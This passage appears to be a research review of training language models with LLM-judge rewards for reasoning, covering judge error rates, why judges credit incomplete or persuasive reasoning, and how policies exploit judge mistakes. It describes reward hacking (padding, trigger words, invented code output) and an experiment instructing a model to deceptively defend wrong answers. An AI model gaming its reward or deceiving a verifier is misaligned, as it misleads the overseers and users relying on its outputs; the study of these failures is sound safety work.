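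Gemma's rationale scores rose least under its training judge, by 6.7 points, compared with 9.5 under Qwen 3 32B and 11.8 under Llama 3.1 70B. This counts in CoRA's favor, because if Gemma had only learned the training judge's quirks, its scores should have risen most under that judge. The higher scores could reflect better reasoning or a more convincing style that all three judges overrate.

Xiong and colleagues also run a test without a judge, in which they train a simple classifier to predict whether an answer is right from surface features of the rationale, such as its length, number of steps, hedging words and repetition. The classifier's score is the chance that it ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For Qwen2.5 7B on MathQA, the score rises from 0.592 with answer-only GRPO to 0.741 with CoRA. For Gemma on MedQA, it rises only from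 0.503 to 0.554, so the style of Gemma's medical rationales is almost no help in predicting whether the answer is right. A knowledgeable reader could do better, because the classifier doesn't understand the medical content.

### Training with question-specific criteria

Two other research teams gave their judges criteria specific to each question, which CoRA's rubric lacks. They found clearer improvements in reasoning, but they also relied on models to measure the results.

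Jia, Zhang and colleagues' multimodal *AutoRubric* rewards a solution for each checkpoint it meets. The checkpoints come from the model's own correct solutions. A lightly trained version of the policy, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, attempts each problem eight times. If more than three attempts reach the right answer, GPT-OSS 120B compares the successful ones and turns their common steps into a checklist of usually three or four items. The idea is that most correct solutions will contain the necessary steps, while mistakes and digressions will vary from one solution to the next.

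This process produced checklists for 26,144 of the 38,870 training problems. In a small human evaluation, 100 checklists received an average rating of 4.18 out of 5. The judge that applies the checklists during training is GPT-OSS 20B, as in CoRA.

Jia and colleagues measure standard accuracy, which considers only the answer, and *strict accuracy*, which also requires the reasoning to lead to that answer. A separate judge checks whether it does, without seeing the gold answer. If a model's reasoning arrives at 11 but the model then gives the correct answer, 20, the response counts toward standard accuracy but not strict accuracy. The results below are averages over five benchmarks.

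| Training of Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Standard accuracy | Strict accuracy | Right answers that conflict with the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.04% | 45.24% | 3.80% |
| Answer check only | 53.75% | 47.06% | 6.69% |
| Answer check and judge, no checkpoints | 53.11% | 49.43% | 3.68% |
| Answer check and judge, with checkpoints | 55.26% | 53.24% | 2.02% |

Answer-only training raised standard accuracy by 4.7 points but strict accuracy by only 1.8, because more of the right answers conflicted with the reasoning. Adding a judge with general instructions reversed the increase in these conflicts. Giving the judge checkpoints raised strict accuracy by a further 3.8 points.

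This last comparison separates the effect of question-specific criteria from the effect of having a judge at all, and CoRA's experiments don't include one like it. Strict accuracy also rose steadily as Jia and colleagues increased the share of training problems with checklists from 0% to 20%, 40% and 67%, which makes a chance result less likely.

But strict accuracy measures consistency, and an incomplete argument can be consistent. A response that tests five values of n² + n + 41, finds them all odd and answers "always odd" would pass. Checklists can also miss gaps in reasoning. If all the successful attempts skip a necessary step, it won't appear on the list, and if they all use the same shortcut, the shortcut may become a checkpoint. Problems with three or fewer successful attempts get no checklist, so the method helps least with reasoning on the hardest problems. It also lengthens each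 training step by about 40%, even though the judge checks the whole list in one call.

Mang and colleagues target unsound derivations directly. For each mathematics problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro writes a rubric designed to catch the six types of unsound solution that their annotators identified. A rubric might require the solution to check that the conditions for an operation hold, or to prove a general claim instead of inferring it from examples. Each rubric is supposed to accept any valid method.

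Gemini then scores a varied set of solutions from 0 to 10, and Mang and colleagues train a 4-billion-parameter model to reproduce those scores. That model provides the reward for training Qwen3-4B on about 9,000 problems. The baseline is Qwen3-4B trained for the same 200 steps with an answer check as the reward.

Their main result is for AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems. They count a problem as solved if at least one of 1,024 attempts has both the right answer and a derivation that Gemini grades as sound. The answer-only model solved 26.7%, and the rubric-trained model solved 62.6%.

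That gain corresponds to about 11 problems. A problem counts as solved if any one of 1,024 attempts is accepted, so even a low rate of mistaken acceptances could inflate the result. A user who receives one response should expect a smaller benefit. Still, the rubric-trained model also did better with fewer attempts on all four mathematics benchmarks.

A more serious concern is that Gemini wrote the rubrics, supplied the scores for training the reward model and judged which final solutions were sound. If Gemini tends to miss a certain kind of gap, the policy could learn to leave that gap and still pass the final test. To address this, Mang and colleagues compared Gemini's verdicts with those of human experts. Gemini's F1 score for detecting unsound solutions, which reflects both misses and false alarms, was 0.90, and Gemini showed no preference for the rubric-trained model. CoRA's evaluation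 has no equivalent check.

The unsound solutions all reached the right answer. The changes in their types are more relevant to incomplete reasoning than the headline figure is.

| Type of unsound solution | Answer-only training | Rubric training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miracle steps | 175 | 50 | −71% |
| Neglected preconditions | 232 | 113 | −51% |
| Unverified assumptions | 213 | 167 | −22% |
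| Errors that don't affect the answer | 67 | 118 | +76% |

Rubric training was most effective against miracle steps, where the correct expression suddenly appears after confused working. It was much less effective against unverified assumptions, such as assuming that a triangle is equilateral when the problem doesn't say so. Such an assumption can look like an ordinary step, which may make it harder for the reward model to detect.

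Mang and colleagues attribute the increase in harmless errors to longer, more detailed solutions, which leave more room for mistakes. They also argue that the policy isn't just padding its answers to earn more reward, because longer responses were less likely to pass verification (a correlation of −0.24). This isn't conclusive, since harder problems could cause both longer responses and more failures.

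The reward model was informative but lenient. Of the solutions it scored 0, 98.2% were unsound, but so were 17.6% of those it scored 10. When Mang and colleagues used its scores to detect unsound solutions, the F1 was 0.693. A Qwen3-4B judge given only a description of the six types reached about 0.55, and a reward model trained to score individual steps reached about 0.38.

The rubrics may not account for all of this advantage, because the reward model also learned from the scores of a much stronger model, Gemini. Separating the two effects would require having Gemini score solutions without rubrics. Mang and colleagues judged this too expensive, estimating that step-by-step scoring would take about 200 calls per problem, compared with one to write a rubric.

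### When a reasoning reward adds little

Some studies include a reasoning reward but don't isolate its effect. In *Judge Before Answer*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to notice false premises in questions about images. One reward came from a judge that assessed whether the reasoning was coherent, relevant and supportive of the final answer. The model's score for recognizing false premises rose from 75.9% to 79.5%, but it was also trained on worked examples and rewarded for format and correctness. No experiment removed only the reasoning reward.

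Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran that comparison in *TruthRL*, and the reasoning reward brought little benefit. Their method teaches models to admit when they don't know something by giving 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know", and −1 for a wrong answer. They measure truthfulness as the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

They then combined a judge's score for reasoning, r, with the outcome reward, o, in three ways. The multiplicative version uses o(1 + r), and the additive version uses o + 0.5r. The conditional version multiplies o by r only when the answer is right. The table shows the resulting rewards for poor reasoning (r = 0) and good reasoning (r = 1). They trained Llama 3.1 8B and tested it on CRAG, a set of factual questions that the model answered using retrieved web pages.

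| Reward | Right answer, poor → good reasoning | Wrong answer, poor → good reasoning | Truthfulness | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 1 → 1 | −1 → −1 | 37.2 | 56.6 |
| Multiplicative | 1 → 2 | −1 → −2 | 37.0 | 54.7 |
| Additive | 1 → 1.5 | −1 → −0.5 | 36.1 | 59.1 |
| Conditional | 0 → 1 | −1 → −1 | 35.6 | 55.1 |

The untuned model had a reasoning score of 50.2. Training on outcomes alone raised it to 56.6, and only the additive reward did better, though it lowered truthfulness by 1.1 points. The other two versions of the reward lowered both reasoning and truthfulness scores. Wei and colleagues report no error margins for these small differences, and they describe all three versions as heuristics.

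The formulas may partly explain the results. The multiplicative reward penalizes a wrong answer more when its reasoning is good, which is the opposite of CoRA's small credit for support. The conditional reward gives a right answer with poor reasoning the same reward as "I don't know", which weakens the incentive to answer correctly. Of the three, only the additive reward favors good reasoning whether the answer is right or wrong.

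The judge may matter more than the formula. Unlike CoRA's judge, this one is given the correct answer, and its verdicts closely track whether the model's answer is right. For the untuned model, it approved the reasoning behind 92% of right answers, 12.1% of wrong answers and none of the "I don't know" responses, so its score adds little to an answer check. Its instructions also focus on whether the reasoning is relevant and precise enough to answer the question, and don't include a separate check for missing steps.

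## Why judges accept plausible but incomplete reasoning

A judge may credit an incomplete response even when it is instructed to check every part of a requirement. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) examined 53,447 cases in which a judge wrongly credited a rubric criterion, and sorted them by type of error.

The cases come from four training runs at Scale AI on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. GPT-4o-mini judged two of the runs, and the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B judged the other two. Neither judge changed during training. A credit counted as wrong if all three members of a *reference panel* (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) rejected it. The panel never supplied rewards. For each wrong credit, GPT-5.4 compared the judge's explanation with the panel's and described the mistake in one sentence. A smaller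 model then classified each description by type of mistake.

The descriptions deliberately leave out the subject matter, so the examples below are invented. They imagine a question about an injured ankle.

| Group | Error | Share | Criterion | What the response does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a compound requirement met (36.0%) | One required element is missing | 32.9% | Advises rest and lists warning signs | Advises rest only |
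| | The list is too short | 3.1% | Names three signs of a fracture | Names two |
| Unstated content treated as stated (34.6%) | The judge infers the claim | 17.9% | States that the patient should not put weight on the ankle | Recommends crutches |
| | A reason or qualification is missing | 16.6% | Recommends an X-ray because the patient cannot stand | Recommends an X-ray |
| Match at the wrong level of detail (29.4%) | A related concept passes as the right one | 8.3% | Identifies a torn ligament | Identifies a torn tendon |
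| | Only the topic matches | 21.1% | Recommends a second examination after five days | Calls follow-up care important |

The boundaries between types are blurry. An X-ray recommendation without its reason could also count as half of a compound requirement.

In about 71% of the cases, the response only partly meets a requirement or doesn't state content that the criterion asks for. But the rubrics mostly ask for content to be present, and in a sample of the medical rubrics, such criteria carried 90.2% of the weight. When a judge wrongly credits one of these criteria, the required content is nearly always missing, so the 71% figure doesn't prove that judges find omissions harder to detect than false statements.

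The judge's instructions already covered the most common error. Under them, the judge could credit a criterion only if the response met every part of it, except that one example was enough for lists beginning with words such as "including". A judge that applied this exception too broadly would make some of the errors in the table, but the panel had the same instructions and rejected these credits.

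GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many wrong credits as GPT-OSS-120B, but the types of error occurred in nearly the same proportions. Mahmoud and colleagues take this as a sign of basic limits in how models check rubrics rather than weaknesses of one model. The evidence for this is limited, because both judges come from OpenAI and the same two models described and sorted all the errors.

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, tested a wider range of judges against human labels. They had 18 models decide whether research reports and records of coding sessions met 2,458 criteria. When they inspected the mistakes of leading models, they also found that judges counted criteria as fully met on partial evidence. But judges made the opposite error too, rejecting responses for lacking something the criterion never required.

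The three judges compared most closely, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, mostly erred on different items. Their errors overlapped by an average of 16.1% for research reports and 20.6% for coding. If overlap means the share of two judges' combined errors that both made, independent mistakes would give roughly 4% and 7%, so the judges share more errors than chance would produce. Judges can therefore make the same types of mistake on different responses.

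### How often judges err

Mahmoud and colleagues also measured the error rates of possible training judges against the panel's majority vote, using responses from an untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The error rates are percentages of all criteria.

| Judge | Medical, wrongly credited | Medical, wrongly rejected | Science, wrongly credited | Science, wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.4 | 3.0 | 4.1 | 2.9 |
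| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8 | 3.2 | 5.5 | 2.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 7.7 | 1.4 | 8.4 | 1.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 5.0 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5-nano | 7.7 | 2.9 | 13.0 | 2.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3 | 6.8 | 19.8 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1 | 1.0 | 31.0 | 1.5 |

These percentages can understate the problem because the untrained model met few of the criteria. The panel gave it about 29% of the available points on a sample of medical rubrics. If it also met about 29% of the criteria, roughly one in six of the credits given by GPT-OSS-20B, which is also CoRA's training judge, were wrong, as were almost one in three of those given by GPT-4o-mini.

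The same estimate also shows that a judge can wrongly credit criteria without being lenient. In medicine, GPT-OSS-20B credited about 7% of the criteria that responses failed, but it rejected about 15% of those they met. Wrong credits still slightly outnumbered wrong rejections because responses failed more criteria than they met. Qwen3-30B-A3B, however, was lenient and credited about half of the failed criteria.

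Studies of judging in mathematics also disagree about whether judges more often accept wrong answers or reject right ones. Gupta and Joshi conclude that model-based verifiers lean toward acceptance, and cite one that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. But they also cite a reward model that accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of right ones.

The panel is an imperfect standard. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the models with medical and science experts on about 6,400 verdicts. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the experts about as well as the panel members did, all with F1 scores close to 80. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. Some of GPT-OSS-120B's apparent errors may therefore reflect a panel that was too strict. The gap between the weak judge and the strong one is better supported, because the experts' verdicts confirm it.

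Tests against human labels give similar results for the best models. In Peng and colleagues' tests, the top *balanced accuracies* were 94.7% for research reports and 89.4% for coding, about the same as the average human annotator's. Balanced accuracy is the average of a judge's accuracy on met and unmet criteria, so guessing gives 50%. GPT-OSS-20B scored 85.6% on research reports and 72.3% on coding. On research reports, it did better on criteria about format (91.9%) than on criteria about logic (82.1%), which are closer to its task in CoRA.

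Scores fall much further on criteria that are hard to decide. *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether judges can tell if a response follows each part of an instruction. On its 1,452 hard items, four strong judges had disagreed even after considering the criterion by itself. Two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, then reviewed the judges' arguments, and an item stayed in the test only if both models agreed on the label.

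The twelve judges' balanced accuracy on the hard items ranged from 55.65% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, only slightly better than guessing, to 84.81% for o3. GPT-4o, a common choice of judge in earlier benchmarks, scored 55.97%, compared with 84.41% on the easier items. GPT-OSS-120B scored 75.89%.

o3's score is hard to interpret because o3 helped set the labels, but Gemini 3 Pro scored almost as high (83.04%) without that advantage. When people checked a sample of 160 easy and hard items, they agreed with the labels 85.0% of the time. Scores above 80% may therefore be close to the highest that the test can measure. The low scores don't describe ordinary performance either, since Pan and colleagues selected these items because judges disagreed on them. But borderline cases matter in training. A rationale with one subtle gap is more likely to resemble a hard item than an easy one.

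### Possible causes

Several explanations fit these errors, but the evidence for each is indirect.

A judge can match a statement directly to a criterion, but it has to search the response to detect an omission. For example, if a criterion requires both advice to rest and warning signs, and a response only advises rest, the judge can match that advice to the criterion. To reject the response, it must also check the rest of the text for warning signs and find none. A sentence on a similar topic could end that search too early, which would explain why judges so often accept half of a requirement, or a general remark in place of a specific claim.

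One result from Pan and colleagues complicates this explanation. The accuracy of four judges ranged from 72.3% to 86.8% on criteria that require certain content, and from 71.4% to 87.8% on criteria that forbid it. Confirming that something is absent was apparently no harder than confirming that it is present.

But a criterion that forbids something specifies what to look for, while CoRA's axes don't list the steps a rationale needs. None of these studies ran a direct test, which would delete a necessary step from some complete rationales, insert a false statement into others, and compare how often judges notice each change.

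A judge may also fill gaps in a response from its own knowledge, as any competent reader does, since ordinary writing leaves out a lot. For example, it may read "use crutches" as an instruction to keep weight off the ankle. If it can already supply the proof that n² + n + 41 is always odd, it may not notice that five examples don't prove it. Zhou and colleagues observed that verifiers have a habit of solving a problem before grading it. This could make the gap-filling worse, because a judge that has its own argument for the answer can mistake that argument for the one in the response.

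In 17.9% of wrong credits, the judge inferred an unstated claim, which fits this explanation. But if knowledge were the main cause, judges with more knowledge should make a larger share of their errors this way. GPT-OSS-120B presumably has more knowledge than GPT-4o-mini, yet its mix of errors was nearly the same. It also made far fewer errors of every type, so its better overall judgment outweighed any added tendency to fill gaps.

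Judges may also mistake fluent writing for valid reasoning. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of process reward models, which score a solution step by step. When the researchers rephrased the responses of a policy trained against one of these models, 43% of the policy's gain in reward disappeared. If rephrasing left the logic unchanged, much of the gain had come from wording. Process reward models are trained scorers rather than judges working from a prompt, so the result may not carry over to CoRA. Attackers have exploited similar weaknesses to get some judges to approve responses that contain no reasoning.

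A judge is more likely to rely on a general impression if it has to decide quickly. Pan and colleagues tested this with two judges, which evaluated criteria either one at a time or all together, with or without a written rationale for each verdict. The table shows the judges' balanced accuracy on a mixture of easy and hard items.

| How the judge works | Qwen2.5-32B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All criteria together, no rationale | 60.95% | 63.40% |
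| All criteria together, with rationale | 69.90% | 70.44% |
| One criterion at a time, no rationale | 68.95% | 75.47% |
| One criterion at a time, with rationale | 77.38% | 82.17% |

CoRA's judge is closest to the first row, although it can reason a little before answering. The size of the effect depends on the task. When Mahmoud and colleagues had judges grade each medical criterion separately, agreement with experts changed by less than 1.5 percentage points. Their prompt already required an explanation for every verdict, which may have provided much of the benefit.

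### How arguments change judgments

The only argument CoRA's judge reads is one for the committed answer. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2025) measured how much such an argument can affect people and models, using questions about everyday situations.

The study used 100 multiple-choice questions from two commonsense datasets, keeping the correct option and one wrong option for each. GPT-4o wrote an argument for and an argument against every option. The arguments pointed to circumstances that would make an option more or less likely, but added no evidence about the situation. For example, a dropped glass might bounce if it landed on a trampoline. Five people and 17 models then rated how plausible each option was, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely).

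The table shows how far the average rating moved from its level without any argument. The figures are averages over the two datasets.

| Raters | Option | Argument for | Argument against | Both arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Wrong | +0.46 | −0.47 | −0.06 |
| | Correct | −0.35 | −1.24 | −0.70 |
| OpenAI models | Wrong | +0.96 | −0.75 | +0.21 |
| | Correct | +0.26 | −1.72 | −0.57 |
| Other models | Wrong | +0.87 | −0.46 | +0.26 |
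| | Correct | +0.37 | −1.15 | −0.34 |

An argument for a wrong option led every group to rate that option as more plausible, and the models' ratings rose about twice as much as people's. Arguments for correct options raised ratings much less, partly because those ratings were already high.

People rated correct options lower when they read an argument for them. Palta and colleagues suggest that people may not expect anyone to argue for something obvious, so reading a defense of an obvious answer may make them less certain of it.

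Giving each option an argument in its favor shrank the gap between ratings of correct and wrong options by more than a third in every group, which is the important result for a judge. People rated correct options about 1.9 points above wrong ones without arguments, but only about 1.0 point above them with arguments. The gap fell from 1.9 to 1.2 for the OpenAI models and from 1.2 to 0.7 for the other models. The raters still preferred the correct options on average.

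Raters moved in whichever direction the argument pointed. They weren't simply inclined to call things plausible, since arguments against an option had a larger effect on correct options than on wrong ones. When the models read arguments both for and against an option, they still rated wrong options slightly higher than they had with no argument. The length of an argument made little difference, which counts against the idea that longer text alone impressed raters.

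The experiment measures the plausibility of answers rather than the quality of reasoning. A support score is meant to depend on the rationale, but it is a problem if a rationale can raise its own score by making the conclusion feel likely. Rationales may also persuade more easily on everyday questions than on medical or mathematical ones, where facts and calculations limit what can be argued. But the judge can only enforce those limits if it knows the facts and checks the calculations.

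### When judges resist wrong arguments

Persuasive arguments don't always succeed. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the correct answer to each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond but instructed it to defend a wrong one. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, acted as the verifier. It wasn't told about the deception and could question the argument for up to 12 rounds before accepting or rejecting the answer.

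The verifier accepted 12 of the 198 wrong answers (6.1%). In a second test, Sonnet was also told that the verifier was a smaller model and to keep its defense convincing. The verifier then accepted 18 (9.1%), but a difference this small could easily be due to chance.

These rates are low partly because the verifier, Haiku, is strict. When Sonnet answered the same questions without instructions to deceive, Haiku accepted only 101 of its 151 correct answers (67%). It also accepted 7 of Sonnet's 47 unintentional wrong answers (15%), a higher rate than for the deliberately wrong ones, though the sample is small. Sonnet probably made these mistakes on harder questions, where Haiku would also have more trouble.

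Results on harder questions support that reading. On 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult expert questions, Haiku accepted 32.1% of Sonnet's wrong answers and only 25.0% of its correct ones, so its acceptance gave no useful sign that an answer was right. A stronger pair, with GPT-5.5 answering and Gemini 3.1 Pro checking, did better on the same questions. Gemini accepted 73.5% of the correct answers, but also 36.9% of the wrong ones.

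Zhang and colleagues suggest that Haiku may lack the knowledge to check difficult claims and may challenge only the parts it partly understands. Such a verifier could question a response at length without checking the step its answer depends on.

Their verifier also has an advantage over CoRA's judge, which sees only the finished text, because it can ask questions. If a rationale skips a step, the verifier can ask why the conclusion follows and see whether the other model supplies the missing reason. The tests also don't show whether a verifier detects gaps in the reasoning behind right answers. If a verifier rejects an answer because it has a better one, that may not help it when the answer is right and only the argument is incomplete.

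### People who rely on explanations

Human readers, including CoRA's intended users, can also mistake a convincing explanation for a sound one. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2024 fact-checking study in which explanations from language models helped people work faster but also led them to accept wrong answers that seemed convincing.

In experiments on *consultancy*, a model was assigned to argue for an answer, which was wrong half the time, and a judge could question it. Judges, both human and model, were less accurate than in debates, where two models argued for opposing answers. Many of the human judges' errors occurred because the model had obscured the relevant evidence. In a debate, the second model has a reason to bring up evidence that the first leaves out. In consultancy, as in CoRA, nobody argues the other side, so the judge has to notice what is missing without help.

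## How training enlarges the judge's errors

A judge's error rate can rise sharply during training even if the judge never changes, because the rate depends on the responses it grades and training changes those responses. Suppose 80 of 100 responses fail to recommend a second examination after five days, and the judge wrongly credits four of the 80, an error rate of 5%. If the four mistakes are random, nothing distinguishes the credited failures from the others, so the policy has no pattern to learn. But if the judge credits exactly those failing responses that call follow-up care important, the reward makes that remark more common. Once every failing response includes it, the judge wrongly credits all of them, an error rate of 100%.

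### Why random errors mostly slow learning

Gupta and Joshi use a simple model of random errors in their survey of 58 studies. The true reward r\* is 1 for a good response and 0 for a bad one. The judge wrongly credits bad responses at a rate ρ⁺ and wrongly rejects good ones at a rate ρ⁻. Its reward r̃ then has the average value

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r^*] = \rho^+ + (1-\rho^+-\rho^-)\,r^*$$

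The first term is the same for every response, so it disappears when GRPO subtracts the group's mean. What remains is the true reward multiplied by the signal factor

$$J = 1-\rho^+-\rho^-$$

A perfect judge has a J of 1. At 0.5, the average gap in reward between good and bad responses is half as large, so the policy learns more slowly but still in the right direction. At 0, the verdicts contain no information, and below 0, bad responses score higher on average. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the size of the advantages but not their direction.

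Policies can still learn when the reward contains a lot of random error. In one experiment in the survey, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, a mathematics test, even though the reward was reversed on 40% of the training questions, which gives a J of only 0.2. With clean rewards, the model scored only slightly higher, at 75.85%.

The formula isn't a reliable forecast, though. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% of rewards reversed, which gives a J of 0.4. In coding experiments with a J of 0.3, policies scored 16.0 when most errors were wrong rejections and 14.6 when most were wrong credits, compared with 20.8 without errors. Slower learning can also produce a worse final model if training is short or penalizes moving away from the starting policy, and both conditions apply to CoRA.

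The larger problem is that the formula assumes all bad responses are equally likely to be wrongly credited. If a judge credits 90% of bad responses that have some feature and 1% of those that don't, the first term no longer cancels. Bad responses with the feature get more reward on average than other bad responses, so training makes the feature more common. The false-positive rate then rises, and a J measured before training is out of date.

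A systematic error does less harm if the policy can't trigger it. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of coding problems whose faulty tests accepted some wrong programs. The faults raised the training reward by 8.37 points but barely affected accuracy on new problems, and the share of wrong acceptances didn't grow over 800 training steps.

### Planting errors in a perfect checker

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues tested which errors a policy exploits. They chose sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can check perfectly, and planted one kind of error in the checker at a time. They trained OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B-Base with a variant of GRPO. Both models started at about 20% accuracy and could reach about 90% with an accurate checker.

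| Planted error | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random mistakes | Slower learning, usually with a similar final result |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Slower learning, with a similar final result |
| Accepts wrong answers close to the right one | Stops improving too early |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | Stops improving too early |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | Falls almost to zero |

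Gupta and Joshi report a final accuracy of 64.3% when the rewarded word was "Certainly" and 0.6% when it was "python", compared with 85.6% for the accurate checker. With "Certainly", the policy began its response with the word and then mostly did the arithmetic as before. Rewarding "python" also taught the policy a harmful habit of writing code it couldn't run and inventing the output.

Egashira and colleagues capture this difference with a measure called *conditional advantage*. They calculate each response's advantage from the true rewards, then average over S_t, the set of responses that contain the trigger t:

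$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y_i \in S_t} A^*(y_i)$$

In a group with two right and two wrong responses, the true advantage is +1 for each right response and −1 for each wrong one. If the trigger appears in both right responses and one wrong one, its conditional advantage is (1 + 1 − 1)/3, or about +0.33.

They repeated the experiment with many three-word phrases as triggers. Common phrases with a negative conditional advantage tended to cause collapse, while common phrases with a positive advantage usually caused a plateau. Rare phrases with a positive advantage could spread along with correct behavior, which also produced a plateau. Rare phrases with a negative advantage faded before they had much effect.

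The checker's initial error rate was a poor predictor of training results. In one comparison, the checker accepted wrong answers within a certain distance of the right one, either both above and below it or on one side only. The one-sided version accepted fewer wrong answers at the start but led to worse results, especially for OLMo3-7B. Egashira and colleagues think it pushed the policy toward consistently guessing too high or consistently guessing too low.

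Wrong rejections were easier to recover from, even when they were nearly universal. When the checker rejected every correct answer in English, Qwen3-1.7B-Base learned to answer in Chinese. OLMo3-7B added repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both models then improved at arithmetic.

These experiments used simple sums and all-or-nothing rewards, so applying their results to rationales is partly guesswork. Skipping steps is common from the start of training, and it may often accompany right answers because easy questions need fewer steps. A judge that overlooks skipped steps would then be more likely to cause a plateau than a collapse. Rationales would soon earn nearly full marks, and the score would no longer distinguish complete ones from incomplete ones. CoRA's answer check also protects accuracy, but it can't rank the responses in a group whose answers are all right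 or all wrong.

### Four training runs with fixed judges

Mahmoud and colleagues also tracked how judge errors changed during training, using the same four runs from which they had classified the errors. They trained the policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for five passes over either 12,519 medical prompts or 19,806 science prompts, with GPT-4o-mini as the weak judge and GPT-OSS-120B as the strong one.

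Every 25 steps, they looked for criteria that the judge credited but hadn't credited at the previous checkpoint. The *exploitation rate* is the weighted share of these new credits that all three members of the reference panel reject.

| Run | Wrong share of newly credited criteria |
|---|---|
| Medical, weak judge | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science, weak judge | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medical, strong judge | 15–21%, with no upward trend |
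| Science, strong judge | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

By the end of the weak-judge medical run, about two of every three new credits were wrong. With larger policies of 14 billion and 32 billion parameters, the share of wrong new credits again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

The exploitation rate can rise even if the policy hasn't learned to trigger the judge's errors. The policy may make the easy, genuine improvements first, and as those run out, the judge's mistakes will make up a larger share of new credits even if their number stays the same.

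The panel's scores are better evidence. In the weak-judge medical run, the policy's score from the panel rose from 24.6% to 37.9% and then slipped to 36.0% by step 450, while the score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising until about the end. The policy's HealthBench score also rose, from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, and then fell to 27.7%. (The paper says the policy lost 25% of its gain, but these scores give about 20%.) With the strong judge, the policy reached 31.9% and finished at 31.6%.

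If the untrained policy met about 29% of the medical criteria, as estimated earlier, GPT-4o-mini had a signal factor J of about 0.62, which predicts slower learning but not this decline. On the same estimate, J is about 0.77 for GPT-OSS-20B, CoRA's judge. That is reassuring about random errors but doesn't show whether a policy could learn to exploit the judge.

### When the rubric itself is the problem

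A judge that applies the rubric accurately can still reward worse responses. Mahmoud and colleagues took the final policy from the strong-judge medical run and had the panel's models compare it with the original on 500 prompts. The models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they judged with the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged without them.

The judges without rubrics also rated the responses from 1 to 7 on several dimensions.

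| Dimension | Original | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The sampled medical rubrics help explain this pattern. Criteria for what to include made up 90.2% of their weight, and criteria for avoiding errors or unwanted content made up only 8.6%. Training raised satisfaction of the criteria for what to include from 27.6% to 42.5%, while satisfaction of the criteria for what to avoid slipped from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain, from 25.6% to 60.4%, was for safety disclaimers, which are easy to add to almost any medical response.

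The average response also grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. For a given prompt, responses that met more of the inclusion criteria tended to contain more false claims, but the share of claims that were false hardly changed, so the extra errors seem to come mainly from making more claims. Mahmoud and colleagues emphasize that these are correlations and that they didn't test the cause by changing the rubrics.

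The comparison may also exaggerate the loss of quality. The judges without rubrics had instructions to rate conciseness and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate response. These instructions favor the original policy. On HealthBench prompts, the overall rating fell by only 0.24 points, and the trained policy scored much higher than the original on the physicians' rubrics.

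Rewarding required content led the policy to omit less, which helps with incomplete reasoning. But a response can cover more topics without connecting them to its conclusion. CoRA's rubric partly avoids this problem because it scores coherence and factual correctness rather than whether the response mentions listed items. However, it has no criterion for relevance or brevity, so a policy might raise its score by padding the rationale.

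### A warning sign that needs no second judge

Checking every verdict with three stronger models takes a lot of compute, so Mahmoud and colleagues propose a less demanding measure, the *self-internalization gap*, which compares how the policy behaves with and without access to the rubric.

First, the policy receives the rubric as an instruction and writes ten responses to each of 300 test prompts. The researchers then measure how probable the policy finds each response under two conditions, one with the rubric in its instructions and one without. If ℓ is the average log-probability per token, the gap is

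$$\Delta = \mathrm{mean}\big(\ell_{\text{without rubric}} - \ell_{\text{with rubric}}\big)$$

If a response averages −0.9 without the rubric and −0.6 with it, its contribution is the difference, −0.3. A gap close to zero means that the policy already tends to write from the prompt alone what it would write with the rubric as a guide.

Responses the policy writes with the rubric in view make a useful target because they follow the rubric well. In the weak-judge medical run, the panel scored these responses between 75% and 83%, and never scored responses written without the rubric above 38%. The gap should narrow if the policy is learning what the rubric asks for, and should stop narrowing or widen if it is learning to exploit the judge.

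This happened in all four runs. The gap correlated with the panel's score at between 0.91 and 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. With the weak judge, the gap stopped improving midway through training, but nothing in the judge's own score indicated that training should stop.

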